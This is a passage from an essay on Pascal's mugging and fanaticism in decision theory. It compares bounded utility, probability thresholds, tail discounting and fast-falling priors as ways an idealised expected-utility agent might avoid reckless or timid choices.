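- It is timid: in some cases, no increase in the payoff makes up for a very slight fall in its probability.
- It is non-transitive: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

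An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper bound, and timid if it does.

A reckless agent values the St Petersburg gamble above every payoff the gamble could produce, so it would give up whatever it won to play again. It also prefers any positive probability of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If these people were reckless, they would probably devote almost all their resources to looking for one instead of building a utopia. They could avoid this by giving infinite payoffs probability zero, but then, under the ratio formula, no evidence could ever change their minds.

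### Bounded utility

If a utility function is bounded, all expected utilities are finite, and a mugger can't make an offer arbitrarily valuable by naming a larger number. Suppose the utility of a world with N lives is 1 − 2^(−N/10⁸), so each additional 100 million lives halves the distance to the upper limit of 1. Starting from an empty world, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a googolplex of lives adds at most 10⁻³⁰ to expected utility, while one certain life adds about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

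However, the limit has to be low enough. If the highest possible utility were worth 10⁴⁰ lives, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of reaching it would be worth about ten billion lives, and the agent would still pay the mugger.

A low limit on utility can lead to bad choices even when the good outcome is very likely. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes an agent that is almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ people, but thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that it is alone. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is large, and the other adds a single life if the agent is alone. With the utility function above, a world of 10¹⁰ people is so close to the limit that the 10⁶⁰ extra lives add only about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The single life adds about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplied by its probability, that gain is 7 × 10⁻²⁷, almost 9,000 times as much. The agent therefore chooses the second option, even though the first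 would almost certainly add 10⁶⁰ lives.

Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that the badness of suffering could have a limit, since one more miserable life seems just as bad however many there already are. An agent that is unsure whether there is a limit may still be reckless. If its utility is a weighted average of a bounded function and an unbounded one, the average is unbounded as long as the unbounded function has any weight.

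### Ignoring small probabilities

The agent could instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. Barrett lists later proposals by Buffon (1 in 10,000), Condorcet (1 in 144,768) and Bradley Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion). *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025) observes that there has been comparatively little discussion of how to choose a threshold in a principled way.

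This rule has the same weakness as Ortoleva's, because its effect depends on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. Ten more years of happy life might have a probability of 1/2, but each specific way those years could go has a tiny probability, and the agent can't ignore them all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping neighbouring outcomes before applying the threshold. The agent then has to decide how large the groups should be.

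Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which avoids this question. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ones at each end, up to a total probability equal to the threshold, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into equally good parts then makes no difference. But the agent must prefer one life with a probability just above the threshold to 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

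Barrett replies that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap of sand, so we shouldn't expect to find an exact point where a probability becomes too small to matter. This explains why each of the devil's swaps looks attractive although the whole series doesn't. It is less helpful to an agent who has to accept or refuse when the probability falls in the vague region.

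Tail discounting also makes choices depend on things the agent can't affect. In one of Barrett's examples, a charity would certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. The agent ignores the tiny chance and gives to the charity. Now suppose there is also a separate 1 per cent chance of 10²⁷ lives whatever the agent does. An outcome that good is no longer improbable enough to ignore, so the agent counts the extra 10⁻¹⁸ and funds the research. Barrett prefers to apply the threshold to the difference an act makes, so the charity gets the money in both cases. However, *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either to reckless choices or to cyclic preferences.

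*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) uses this kind of dependence to argue for recklessness, since a timid agent's ranking of its options today could depend on events in ancient Egypt. Barrett answers with a result by Russell that reckless agents have a similar problem if value is unbounded. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. One gamble pays 2 on the left, and on the right it pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities that halve each time. A second gamble swaps the two sides. Both give the same chance of every payoff, so they should be equally good. If we add the first gamble's payoffs to each, the first pays 4, 8, 16, 32, … and the second pays 6, 10, 18, 34, …, both with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. The second is now better, although we added the same thing to both. This is a good reply to Wilkinson's argument, but it doesn't make the timid agent's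 choices any less strange.

An agent that ignores small probabilities when it chooses can still update by the ratio formula, so it avoids becoming a Pascal's Muggle. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, it refuses to pay the stranger at first, and it pays if the sky opens and the probability of H rises to 1/2. But its plans conflict with its later choices. Beforehand, it ignores the 10⁻³⁰ chance that the sky will open, so it would accept a penny for making a binding promise never to pay. If the sky opens, it will want to give almost anything to be released from that promise.

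### Priors that fall faster than utilities rise

Finally, the agent could choose a prior under which larger payoffs are so improbable that the sum converges. If Hₙ has a prior of 3 × 4⁻ⁿ and a payoff of 3ⁿ, the expected payoff is 9. Yudkowsky's combination of the leverage and complexity penalties has the same effect. The agent can then keep an unbounded utility function and conditionalise as usual. It will still take some long shots, but only when its evidence makes them likely enough to be worthwhile.

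By the inequality above, such an agent must be very hard to persuade that it can affect a googolplex of lives, so it has the Muggle's problem. It also has to know what it values before it can decide what to believe. For example, the prior 3 × 4⁻ⁿ works for payoffs of 3ⁿ but not for payoffs of 5ⁿ. So two agents with the same evidence but different values might need different priors about the laws of physics.

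A defender can compare this prior to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. We can't justify that preference from experience without already assuming it, but we adopt it because we couldn't learn otherwise. The comparison has some merit, but unlike this prior, a preference for simplicity doesn't change with the agent's utilities. Choosing a prior also doesn't help with the devil's tickets, because the agent already knows each ticket's probability of working.
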